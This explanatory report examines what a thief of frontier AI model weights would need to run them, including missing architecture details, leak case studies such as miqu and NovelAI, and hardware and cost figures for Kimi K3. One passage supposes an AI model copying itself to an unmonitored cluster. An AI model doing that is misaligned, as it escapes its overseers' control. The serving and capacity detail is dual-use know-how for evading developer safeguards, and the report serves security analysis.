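# The skill and infrastructure needed to run and adapt stolen frontier model weights

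## What a thief has, and what is still missing

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Its developer stores it as one or more files of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The trained weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. RAND (2024), a US research organisation with a widely used framework for protecting weights, put the checkpoints of frontier models in the terabytes, so a few ordinary hard disks would hold one.

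Anyone who can read a file can copy it, and security researchers have written at length about how to prevent that. What the thief can then do with the copy depends on the software, hardware, money and skill available. If a stolen model is hard to run, small groups still can't use it and the developer has some time to react. If it is easy to run, nearly all of the protection has to come before the theft.

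Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND estimates that three words take about four tokens. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model uses its weights to calculate which token is likely to come next. The software adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 repetitions.

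In a dense model, every token passes through every weight. Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design instead, in which a small component, the router, sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (Huang, Lou and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, about one in eighteen, are active for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic per token but not the storage. The next token may go to other experts, so whoever steals such a model must keep all 671 billion parameters readily available, which takes 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

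### The parts that are not in the file

A checkpoint does nothing by itself. The developer of a commercial AI service adds other things around it, and a thief who takes only the weights does not get most of them.

| Part | What it does | What the thief has of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Sets out the architecture, that is, the calculations in which the weights take part | Clues in the layout of the file |
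| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number | Nothing, unless the developer stored it beside the weights |
| Serving engine | Loads the checkpoint, runs it on the chips and shares them among users | Not the developer's own, but free public ones such as vLLM and SGLang |
| Accelerators | Chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs | Whatever the thief owns, buys or rents |
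| Engineers | Make the other parts work together and repair them | Whoever the thief employs |
| System-level safeguards | Filter requests, monitor use and close accounts | Nothing, and the thief does not want them |

The tokenizer is tiny compared with the weights, but the model is useless without it because training ties the weights to one particular numbering of tokens. Text encoded with a different tokenizer reaches the model as gibberish.

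RAND listed only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model, the computing power for inference and the architecture. It expected a thief to have little trouble getting the architecture, which is far less information than the weights, can be memorized by an engineer, and must be known by many more employees. RAND also suggested that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, but this is only partly true. The names and shapes of the arrays in a checkpoint usually show how many layers a model has, how wide they are and how many experts there are. Steps that involve no learned numbers, such as the exact rule the router uses to pick experts, may leave no trace in the file.

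A thief who copies the weights does not get the safeguards that run on the developer's computers, which are filters, monitoring and account controls. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, has likewise observed that people who can run a model with published weights on their own or rented machines are harder to monitor than people who reach it through the developer's interface. The thief does get the results of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, because they are stored in the weights.

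A thief may get more than the weights. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code in a security test, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code is different from weights, and it may not include the code that runs a model. Still, an intruder skilled enough to steal a guarded checkpoint has a fair chance of taking other files too.

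### "Fairly small potatoes"

Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center and lead author of its 2024 report, said in a podcast interview that a thief still needs some computing power, perhaps details of the architecture that the weights do not reveal, and people who understand machine learning. But he called all of these "fairly small potatoes relative to being able to produce the weights yourself" (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024).

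The prices he cited are now out of date. They were an estimated $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and less than half a cent to run a large language model for a thousand tokens. At that rate, the cost of training Gemini Ultra would have paid for about 40 trillion tokens of output, so he understandably thought the running cost negligible. But a price per token understates what a thief needs at the start, because it spreads the cost of the hardware over a great many tokens. The thief needs enough hardware to hold the entire model before producing even one token.

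RAND has since stated the claim more strongly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that possession of a frontier model's weights gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research and development. They contrast this with stolen know-how, such as a training recipe, which is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. The contrast is broadly sound, but they assert that the capability is "immediate" without testing it. Both RAND reports drew on experts in security and AI to grade a developer's defences, and neither measured how long an outsider takes to get a large model running. The reports are also not independent of the interview, since Nevo is an author of both.

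The claim is also only relative. A million dollars is much less than the cost of training a frontier model, but far more than most people who might want to misuse one could spend.

### Who could take the weights

RAND sorts attackers by resources into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and it also includes insiders, who have less money but start with access. OC4, the ordinary work of the leading state agencies, is a hundred people with a year and $10 million. OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, is a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion. These budgets cover the break-in, not running the model afterwards. The skills RAND names for the upper classes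 are cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations. The scale is therefore a poor guide to whether a thief can operate a trillion-parameter model, though it gives a fair idea of how much money the thief has.

At present, the most likely thief is a capable state. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that security assessments place both companies at or below level 3 of RAND's five levels of defence, each of which corresponds to a class of attacker. A developer at level 3 can probably keep out criminal groups, but not a capable state. Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report, as Faisal notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews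 Warn* (2026). But Anthropic concedes much of the point in its own risk report of August 2026, which treats state attackers who use novel chains of software flaws as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar.

Nevo's claim is easy to believe of a state that can spend $10 million on a theft, because it can usually find chips and engineers too. The claim is harder to believe of a small group. But a small group can get the weights without stealing them if a state, an insider or a buyer passes on a copy, so someone with an OC1 budget can end up with weights that only an OC4 operation could have stolen.

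As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The nearest precedents are two leaks. In 2023 someone put Meta's Llama online when, as Nevo told Rodriguez, Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers anonymously uploaded Miqu, an unpublished Mistral model, to the sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive responded with a joking request for attribution. Neither company had guarded its model closely, and neither case shows much about how a thief would manage in secret with a model of unknown design. Theft of weights also differs from distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI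 Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms did this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

### What the weights are worth to a thief

The missing parts matter more for some purposes than for others. Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives a useful list of motives, along with reasons why a thief may gain little. Banerjee says he wrote it hastily, and it contains arguments rather than data.

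Two of the motives for theft that Banerjee lists require no working model. A thief could sell the file to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, or publish it out of a belief that AI should be open to all. A third motive is misuse, in which the thief strips out the safeguards and applies the model to mass surveillance or weapons development. A few running copies might be enough for that, depending on the task. The motive Banerjee takes most seriously for states is early access to an unreleased model. He imagines a model that makes AI research go five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use in its own laboratories. Infrastructure matters a great deal here, because a national research programme would need many copies running all day. Banerjee also lists a case with no human thief, in which the model copies itself to an unmonitored cluster and needs the same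 hardware as anyone else would.

But Banerjee doubts that a thief could easily make money by selling access to the model, since even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A public service would also be easy to recognise, because the original developer could have trained the model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, and would only have to type the phrase to check. A buyer might not pay much either if published models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones. The trend seems to support this last point. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers told CBS News that China's embrace of published models is closing the gap in capability with the United States.

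Nevo had already answered part of this. He accepted that a stolen model loses value in a race between countries as newer models appear, but thought it might still give the thief years of advantage. He thought newer models were irrelevant to misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

Banerjee also doubts that stolen weights would do much to help a thief build a successor model. He thinks they reveal little beyond the model's architecture, and building a successor also takes tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice. A reader replied that even what they reveal about the architecture depends on how the developer saved the file, since a bare list of numbers reveals less than a saved program object with its structure intact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go slightly further than Banerjee and hold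 that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. None of them disputes that a thief would gain most from using the model.

### Published models as the test case

There is no stolen frontier model to examine, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. A company that downloads one is in a position similar to a thief's, because it has the file but must supply the chips and the people. Unlike a thief, it can write openly about what the work cost and what went wrong. Open and closed models also overlap in design. Huang and colleagues name Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, as a mixture-of-experts model alongside DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, so lessons about storing and routing experts should carry over at least in outline.

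But the comparison mostly understates the thief's work. The publisher of an open-weight model wants people to use it and normally supplies the tokenizer, settings and working code along with the weights. Even with these, and a publisher available to answer questions, a new model such as Kimi K3 takes integration work before a serving engine can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic would give a thief no such help. They also do not disclose how many parameters their best models have, so any estimate of the hardware needed to run a stolen one is extrapolated from models whose size is public.

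Small mistakes would be especially hard to diagnose. If the thief guesses one detail of the architecture wrongly, the model may still run but produce worse text, and the thief has no reference code to help locate the error. If the model is already on sale, the thief can put the same questions to the developer's public service and compare the answers. That check isn't available for an unreleased model, which Banerjee thinks is the kind most worth stealing.

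## From a file of numbers to working software

Developers usually save a model as a set of named arrays, each a block of numbers with fixed dimensions. In December 2023 the French company Mistral put the weights of its Mixtral model online without explanation, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy worked out several basic facts about the design from the file's metadata, as the newsletter Interconnects noted at the time. A thief has to look elsewhere for information the arrays leave out.

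### What the arrays show and what they leave out

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a useful example because it is very large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and unusual in design. The developer Kuberwastaken converted the model to another file format and listed the 2,760 arrays of its language part in *Kimi K3 GGUF*. One array measures 3,072 by 3,584 by 896, where 896 is the number of experts in the layer. The router picks 16 of those experts for each token, but the array does not show this. That number comes from the small settings files that Moonshot published with the weights.

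The same goes for the activation function, a fixed formula that a model applies to the numbers passing through each layer. K3 uses an uncommon one called SiTU, with two constants that Moonshot chose. Training does not adjust the formula, so the weights include no array for it. Position encoding, which tracks word order, is often a fixed formula too. K3's conventional attention layers use no position encoding, but the list of arrays would generally look the same if they did.

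A less obvious example comes from NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images. It built its image generator on the public model Stable Diffusion, which has a component that processes the user's text. Stable Diffusion uses the output of that component's last layer, but NovelAI said in a blog post that it had switched to the second-to-last layer. This change leaves the shapes of the weight arrays the same, so it can't be detected from the arrays.

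The prompt format is also missing from the arrays. Developers train a chat model on text in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, and the model works best when prompts use the same markers. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* warns users to follow its format strictly or get worse output. K3's format is more elaborate. Most developers publish a text template, but Moonshot supplies a Python program that builds the prompt directly as tokens, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*.

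Some of these gaps would do more harm than others. A slightly wrong prompt format probably leaves a thief with a usable but weaker model, while a wrong routing rule or position encoding could ruin the output. Most of the gaps close if the thief also copies the settings files, which are tiny, and has software that can use them.

Guesses about how long a thief would need without those files vary widely. In the LessWrong forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, someone asked whether thieves could reconstruct an unreleased frontier model from its weights alone. One person guessed that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contained, and that most of it would go into reinventing the algorithms. Another expected the file to reveal quite a bit, thought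 that a standard activation function would not delay a thief for long, and suspected that a model might even work with the wrong one.

These are opinions, and nobody in the thread supported them with a calculation or a test. A million person-years is a thousand engineers working for a thousand years, so the upper figure effectively means never. The most concrete evidence in the thread is an anecdote about Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. Getting Gemma to work properly reportedly took a fair amount of effort, even with a faulty implementation to start from and a paper describing the model. The person who gave the range also called the scenario unrealistic, because thieves could probably take important parts of the code too.

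### Kimi K3, a design the engines did not know

A serving engine contains code for particular families of model designs and can run a new model from one of those families with little change. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, most of the SGLang engine's existing software worked for Kimi K2.5, which had about a trillion parameters but closely resembled models that SGLang already served. Its successor, K3, did not fit the existing software for several unrelated reasons.

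| Part of K3 | What was new | What the engines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text | Memory management for two kinds of stored data |
| Attention residuals | Layers can draw on the output of much earlier layers | New paths through the engine, and new code to keep them fast |
| Experts | 896 in nearly every layer, working on a compressed form of the data | New expert code, since none of SGLang's fitted as it stood |
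| Activation function | SiTU, where K2.5 had the common SwiGLU | Support for SiTU in the fast code for 4-bit weights |
| Vision | A new component for reading images | In SGLang, an image path written from scratch |
| Prompts and replies | A program that builds the prompt, and separate regions in the output for reasoning, answers and tool use | Code to produce the one and read the other |

The attention change was the hardest to accommodate. Attention is the step in which a model brings in information from earlier text. With the usual kind, the engine stores an entry for every token in a memory called the KV cache and never changes that entry afterwards. When many requests begin with the same long instructions, the engine normally processes those instructions once and reuses the stored entries. K3's Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary in each layer and overwrites it at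 every token. This makes very long texts practical to process, but the summary of the instructions is lost as soon as the model reads further. Both teams had to redesign the reuse around copies of the summary saved at chosen points.

Much of the new code came from Moonshot. vLLM (2026), a preview posted before the weights came out, credits Moonshot with the initial model integration and with work on reusing the attention summaries. Engineers at Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, fitted the model into the engine and extended its memory manager. Nvidia wrote fast code for the new attention and the attention residuals, and AMD did the first work for its own chips. The SGLang team also worked with Moonshot and Nvidia, and thanked AMD and three smaller companies.

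The visible part of this work took about two weeks. Moonshot announced K3 in July and promised the weights by the 27th. vLLM published its preview the following week, when K3 already ran in a basic configuration, and announced full support the week after that, on the day the weights came out. But Moonshot had shared details of the architecture in advance, and neither engine's team reports when it started or how many engineers took part. Some of the groundwork was also older, because vLLM had supported Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with the same new kind of attention, since the day that model was released.

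vLLM's engineers write that launch-day support is "rarely one pull request", a pull request being a proposed change to shared code. They say it depends on developers sharing details early and on both sides testing the real checkpoint together. Their account of K3 bears this out. They also have an interest in saying so, because their project relies on early access, and the same post urges other companies to copy Moonshot's schedule, which vLLM had proposed. Above all, the remark is about being ready on a fixed day, at full speed, with every function that paying customers expect. A thief can be late, and can do without most of the functions.

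### Running correctly and running fast

A lot of the K3 work was aimed at speed. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and general-purpose kernels can often do a new calculation slowly before anyone writes a specialized one. The vLLM team kept slower, portable versions of its attention code for chips and settings that the fast version did not cover. Before the team added SiTU to one of its fast paths for experts, K3 would still have run, but on a slower path. Even the redesigned reuse of shared instructions, which the team called the hardest part, is optional and shipped turned off by default for K3.

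Writing fast kernels takes rare skills, but not necessarily a large company. After Moonshot published its own attention kernel, an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, improved it for Nvidia's H100 chip. vLLM's engineers validated his changes on newer chips within a day and added them to the engine. A thief of K3 could have downloaded all of this, but if a stolen model used a secret kind of attention, the thief would have to write even the slow version.

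The slow version still has to work correctly, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. vLLM's team ran standard tests on K3 on launch day, and it scored 97.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 93.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The team warned that a low score more often meant a truncated answer than a wrong one, because K3 reasons at length before it replies. The team had also seen K3 occasionally request an outside tool in a format that the model's own parser did not handle, so the request came back empty. Someone working alone on an unreleased model, with no scores to compare against, could spend days looking for a software fault when the only problem was a length limit.

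The public engine llama.cpp, popular for running models on personal computers, did not support K3 at launch. One person, Kuberwastaken, wrote a program that converted K3's weights to llama.cpp's format, and checked every array against the original. The job took about five minutes on 94 rented machines and cost about $4. But Kuberwastaken's page carries the notice "Nothing here runs yet", because llama.cpp had no code for K3's design.

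Kuberwastaken thought less work remained than K3's size suggested. llama.cpp already had the new attention, which its contributors had added for Kimi Linear through a long series of changes, but it still lacked the attention residuals, the compressed experts, SiTU and some smaller items. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of models, then made its own version of llama.cpp that could run K3. In the discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page, a user reports about six tokens a second on a single workstation, which is slow for a conversation but enough for many other purposes. llama.cpp itself later gained support for K3, and its contributors were still adding functions some time afterwards, according to 0dev's *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3*.

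People outside the launch partnership could port K3 to another engine, but by then working code for it was public in vLLM and SGLang.

### Weights that arrived without code

Mixtral's release is a contrasting test of vLLM's remark, because Mistral gave outsiders very little to start with. Willison (2023) records in *Mixtral of experts* that the company posted a link to an 87-gigabyte download with no further context on Friday 8 December 2023, and published a full description three days later. Outsiders got the model running over that weekend. DiscoResearch's *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert* was a preliminary version released with scores on six standard tests. It built on an even earlier attempt by another programmer and used computing power lent by two research groups. Interconnects reports that someone had fine-tuned Mixtral (trained it further for a new purpose) only two days after the release, before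 there was any official code. According to TheBloke, who published converted copies of models, llama.cpp added support on 13 December, five days after the download appeared.

Outsiders don't always need the developer's help, but Mixtral was an easy case. It had 46.7 billion parameters, a sixtieth of K3's total, and it combined familiar parts. Its design was not really secret either, since Interconnects points to public training code in which the model had first appeared. Small differences also persisted after the official release. In a version of its *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B*, Mistral AI still invites corrections to make the tokenizer in a widely used public library match its own exactly.

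These cases suggest that the difficulty of running a model depends more on how new its design is than on the size of the file. A model that resembles published ones runs on public software almost at once, and competent amateurs can do the work in days. Running a model with new parts takes either specialists who know how those parts work or the owner's code. When the parts are new but documented, as with K3, a handful of expert teams need weeks, perhaps longer. No public case covers parts that are both new and secret, and nobody outside the companies knows how many such parts a closed frontier model contains, which is why the LessWrong range is so wide.

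A closed model probably has much in common with public ones, but a lot can change in a single generation, as it did from K2.5 to K3.

### Three leaks

The leaks on record are the only direct evidence of what people do with weights that an owner did not mean to release, but they are old and involved models that are tiny or weak by today's standards.

The earliest case is NovelAI, which launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and soon afterwards announced that some of its software and source code had leaked. The model had leaked too. According to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a community news page in Chinese, a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion soon worked with the leaked model. By 11 October, the program had a setting that brought its pictures close to those of the official service. Users reported that new versions of the program would start on a graphics card with 4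 gigabytes of memory.

In this case the code leaked along with the model. In November NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, complained that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub was distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. In the notice, which GitHub (2022) published, Anlatan listed 23 more copies and identified part of its server software among the files.

It is less clear whether outsiders needed the stolen code. The free program's main developer, known as AUTOMATIC1111, had added support for hypernetworks, small extra networks that NovelAI used to steer its model. The head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, accused him of stealing the code for that feature. He replied that he had relied on open-source work from 2021 and that NovelAI had used his code. Either way, NovelAI had started from a public model, so outsiders already had most of the software and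 only had to add what NovelAI had changed.

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights is less informative about running a model without its developer's software. Meta itself published the code for running LLaMA, so most people lacked only the weights.

The Mistral model known as miqu is the clearest example of weights that leaked with little else. An anonymous user posted it around 28 January 2024, and a link appeared the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to the post, the prompt format was the same as Mistral's, so others did not have to guess it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that within days people had run the model through standard tests and found it close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one of them. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer bits to save space, and someone quickly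 produced a version in the ordinary format. In most of the early tests, miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best published model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

All of this happened before outsiders knew for certain whose model it was. Mistral's chief executive then said that the company had trained it from Llama 2, which Meta had published the year before. Public software could already run Llama 2, so people could run Mistral's model without any of the company's code.

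The three leaks show that when a model's design is close to a public one, volunteers with almost no budget can get leaked weights running in about a week or less. None of the leaks involved an unfamiliar design without code. They also suggest that a public leak is different from a theft by one group. Thousands of people looked at miqu, and only a few of them had to solve each problem and post the answer. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret has to rely on a private team.

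### Whether the thief gets the code as well

The difficulty of running stolen weights depends largely on whether the thief also takes some of the code. With part of the code, the architecture is not too hard to work out, according to one reply in the LessWrong thread. The program that runs a model must be able to read its weights, so an intruder who reaches the machines that serve the model is already close to that program. NovelAI, for example, lost both its weights and its code.

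Hackers can also steal a developer's code without the weights. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP broke into a system Mistral uses to manage code. The group offered to sell five gigabytes of source code, allegedly used for training, fine-tuning and delivering models, for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed the break-in but said the affected data was not part of its core code. If the hackers' description is accurate, a buyer could have acquired much of what the weights alone don't reveal about Mistral's models.

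Only some kinds of code would help someone run stolen weights. The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of source code in some 1,900 files, and that thousands of copies spread on GitHub before the company had them removed. The code was for Claude Code, a programming assistant that sends requests to Anthropic's models, so it would be of little use to anyone trying to run the models.

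Even the right code may not run immediately on a new system. On launch day, vLLM's public support for K3 worked only through prebuilt packages, because it depended on specific unreleased versions of other software. A company's private code probably has even more unusual dependencies, including the company's own chips and networks. Specialists could still read that code to learn how the model works, then write their own slow version for whatever machines they have.

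## How much hardware one working copy needs

Once the software works, the thief needs a machine that can hold the model. An accelerator calculates quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, and the much newer B300 has about 270. A frontier model is far too large to fit on either, so the serving engine splits it across several chips. The number of chips depends first on memory.

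### Memory for the weights

The calculation is short:

bytes for weights = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, a common precision in training. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the 4-bit figure (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026).

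About half of the extra 0.16 terabytes comes from weights that Moonshot did not store in 4 bits. Only the experts use 4 bits, while attention, the routers and some other parts keep a higher precision, as SGLang's *Kimi K3* explains. The other half is overhead in the 4-bit format, MXFP4, which stores an 8-bit scaling factor for each block of 32 numbers, adding a quarter of a bit per number. *KOSMOS* (2026) describes an 8-bit relative of MXFP4 that also shares one scaling factor among 32 numbers. The dimensions on the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, imply about 2.72 trillion expert weights, which take 1.45 terabytes at 4.25 bits each. The remaining 57 billion or so weights take 0.11 terabytes at 16 bits each, and the total matches the download.

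The number of bits used to store each parameter can affect a model's size more than the number of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, fewer than K3, but its 16-bit version takes 4.89 terabytes, according to *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a guide to running such models on Amazon's cloud. A thief might find either a compact copy prepared for serving or a much larger one left over from training. The thief could compress the larger copy, at some risk to quality.

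### Memory for conversations

Each conversation needs its own memory. In K3, this memory holds the KV cache of the 24 conventional attention layers and the fixed-size summaries of the other 69. According to LMSYS, the cache takes about 27 kilobytes per token and the summaries take about 54 megabytes per conversation. SGLang's article makes clear that both figures are for each chip in a group of eight. In conversations of under 2,000 tokens, the summaries take more memory than the cache.

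A conversation of one million tokens, close to the longest K3 accepts, therefore takes 27 gigabytes plus 54 megabytes on each chip. In the simplest arrangement, all eight chips keep a full copy of the cache, so this one conversation occupies about 216 gigabytes. Eight GB300s, which are B300s paired with Nvidia's own processors, had room for 1.5 million tokens in that arrangement. When LMSYS used software to divide the cache among the chips, the same hardware held 12.2 million tokens, enough for twelve conversations of this length instead of one.

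K3 needs unusually little memory for long conversations, and a stolen model might need much more. SGLang's engineers calculate that the million-token conversation would take about 105 gigabytes per chip if all 93 layers used the kind of attention that K3 uses in 24. Older, uncompressed attention would store 48 kilobytes per layer for each token, or about 4.5 terabytes over 93 layers and a million tokens, which is nearly three times the size of the weights. A thief could still run such a model by keeping conversations short.

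Cheaper memory can also hold part of the cache. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cache that outgrows the accelerators' memory spills into the server's ordinary memory and then onto disk, which are larger but slower.

Moonshot released the weights of an updated model, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the model's 24 conventional layers read at most 2,048 earlier tokens at each step. This reduces reading but probably doesn't save much storage, because the model has to keep every earlier token in case the next step uses it.

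### The smallest machines that work

vLLM's engineers give the minimum for K3 as one server with eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, or sixteen of Nvidia's slightly older B200s. The memory sizes explain the difference. Eight B200s have 1,432 gigabytes, which is less than the weights alone. Eight B300s have 2,144, which leaves about 580 for conversations and working space. The engineers write that the model "can barely fit" in such a server, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a page of setup instructions, recommends several servers for real production traffic.

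Smaller models need much less. The machines and August 2026 prices in the table below come from the AWS guide, and most of the parameter counts come from SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Machine that holds them | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | About 0.5 TB, by the formula | 8 H200s | $63.30 |
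| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Under 1.13 TB | 8 H200s | $63.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s | $142.42 |
| Qwen 3.8, 16-bit | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.89 TB | 72 B200s | $761.90 |

The hardware match for DeepSeek V4 Pro accounts only for the weights. The guide advises allowing total memory of 1.2 to 1.5 times their size, so eight B200s at $113.93 an hour may be a safer choice.

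K3 also runs on older chips if there are enough of them. On 28 July 2026, the day after the weights came out, Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, which are not on vLLM's list, in four servers joined by ordinary Ethernet. Each server first downloaded its own copy of the weights, which took about 32 minutes, and the model was ready eleven minutes after launch. It answered questions, used tools and read an image. Hyperstack rents out H100s and wants customers to try this, but it published the logs. It also started from a configuration that SGLang had already published for this hardware, which a thief with an unfamiliar model would not have.

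Those logs show a cache with room for only 140,352 tokens, although the server accepted the million-token setting. This contradicts Hyperstack's claim that the model ran with its full million-token context. Part of the shortfall came from the weights, which took up about 30% more memory than an even split of the file would require, presumably because every chip kept its own copy of some parts.

Twenty-four H100s have enough memory to hold K3's weights, but Hyperstack says 32 is the only number that works. Its method cuts every layer into equal slices, and K3's dimensions divide evenly among 32 chips but not among 24 or 40. But an operator can also assign different layers to different groups of chips, as one of vLLM's B200 configurations does.

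### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them, at least eight times the minimum. Moonshot's reason is efficiency, and the arithmetic supports this for anyone with many users.

The memory left for conversations grows faster than the number of chips, because the chips can share one copy of the expert weights. Sixty-four B300s have about 17 terabytes of memory. Some arrangements copy the attention weights, about 72 gigabytes, to every chip, but that still leaves about 11 terabytes for conversations. A single eight-chip server has 0.58 terabytes left, so eight times as many chips leave about nineteen times as much memory.

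Running more conversations at once also makes the experts more efficient to use. A chip has to read an expert's weights from memory before it can apply them, and the read takes as long for one token as for thirty. K3 sends each token to one in 56 of a layer's experts, so with 56 conversations running at once, each expert receives one token per step on average. To raise that average to thirty, the operator needs nearly 1,700 conversations at once. Their fixed blocks alone would take about 730 gigabytes, more than one server has left.

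Spreading the experts across chips makes data travel between chips at every layer, which is why Moonshot wants fast links. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 combinations of server layout, network and method of splitting the model. Communication took 89.4% of the time on average. That average includes some poor combinations (the slowest took 3.6 seconds for work that the fastest finished in 0.23), but it suggests that extra chips on a slow network would help little.

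A thief serving a few users can ignore the recommendation, as Hyperstack did. Someone who wanted to sell access, or to run thousands of copies of an AI agent, would face the same hardware constraints as Moonshot.

### The speed limit for one user

To produce a token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory. With one user there are no other tokens to share the reading, which sets a ceiling on speed:

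tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read each second. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) states in its abstract that 104 billion parameters are active for each token. The 16 chosen experts in each layer add up to about 49 billion of these, which take 26 gigabytes, and the other 55 billion take about 110. The chips must therefore read about 136 gigabytes for each token. This is far more than the 52 gigabytes that all the active parameters would take at 4 bits each, because nearly all the parts K3 keeps at higher precision are active for every token.

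A B300 can read about 8 terabytes a second from memory, so eight of them can read 64. At 136 gigabytes per token, that gives about 470 tokens a second, or roughly 350 words, which is much faster than anyone reads.

Long conversations lower the maximum speed because the chips have to read the cache as well as the weights. Each of the eight chips reads about 17 gigabytes of weights per token. With a million tokens of conversation and a full copy of the cache on every chip, each chip reads another 27 gigabytes per token, and the maximum speed falls to about 180 tokens a second.

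Real systems run much slower than the formula's maximum. vLLM's engineers measured 118 tokens a second for one user on sixteen GB300s, about an eighth of what the formula allows. LMSYS attributes the shortfall mainly to delays that build up as each token passes through 93 layers and the chips repeatedly start small programs and wait for one another. The formula is therefore most useful for ruling out hardware whose memory is too slow. Software can compensate for slow memory only by getting several tokens from one pass through the model, which some engines can do.

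### Renting and buying

At the August 2026 price of $142.42 an hour, eight B300s cost about $3,400 a day, $104,000 a month or $1.25 million a year. The price includes power, cooling and the network inside the server. The alternative, sixteen B200s, costs about $228 an hour.

Older chips can be cheaper. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, less than half the price of the B300 server, though at this "spot" rate the provider can take the machines back whenever it needs them. The same number of H100s cost $220 an hour on demand from AWS. Storing each of a model's parameters in fewer bits also saves money. The AWS guide puts GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, at about $104,000 a month at 16 bits per parameter and $46,000 at 8.

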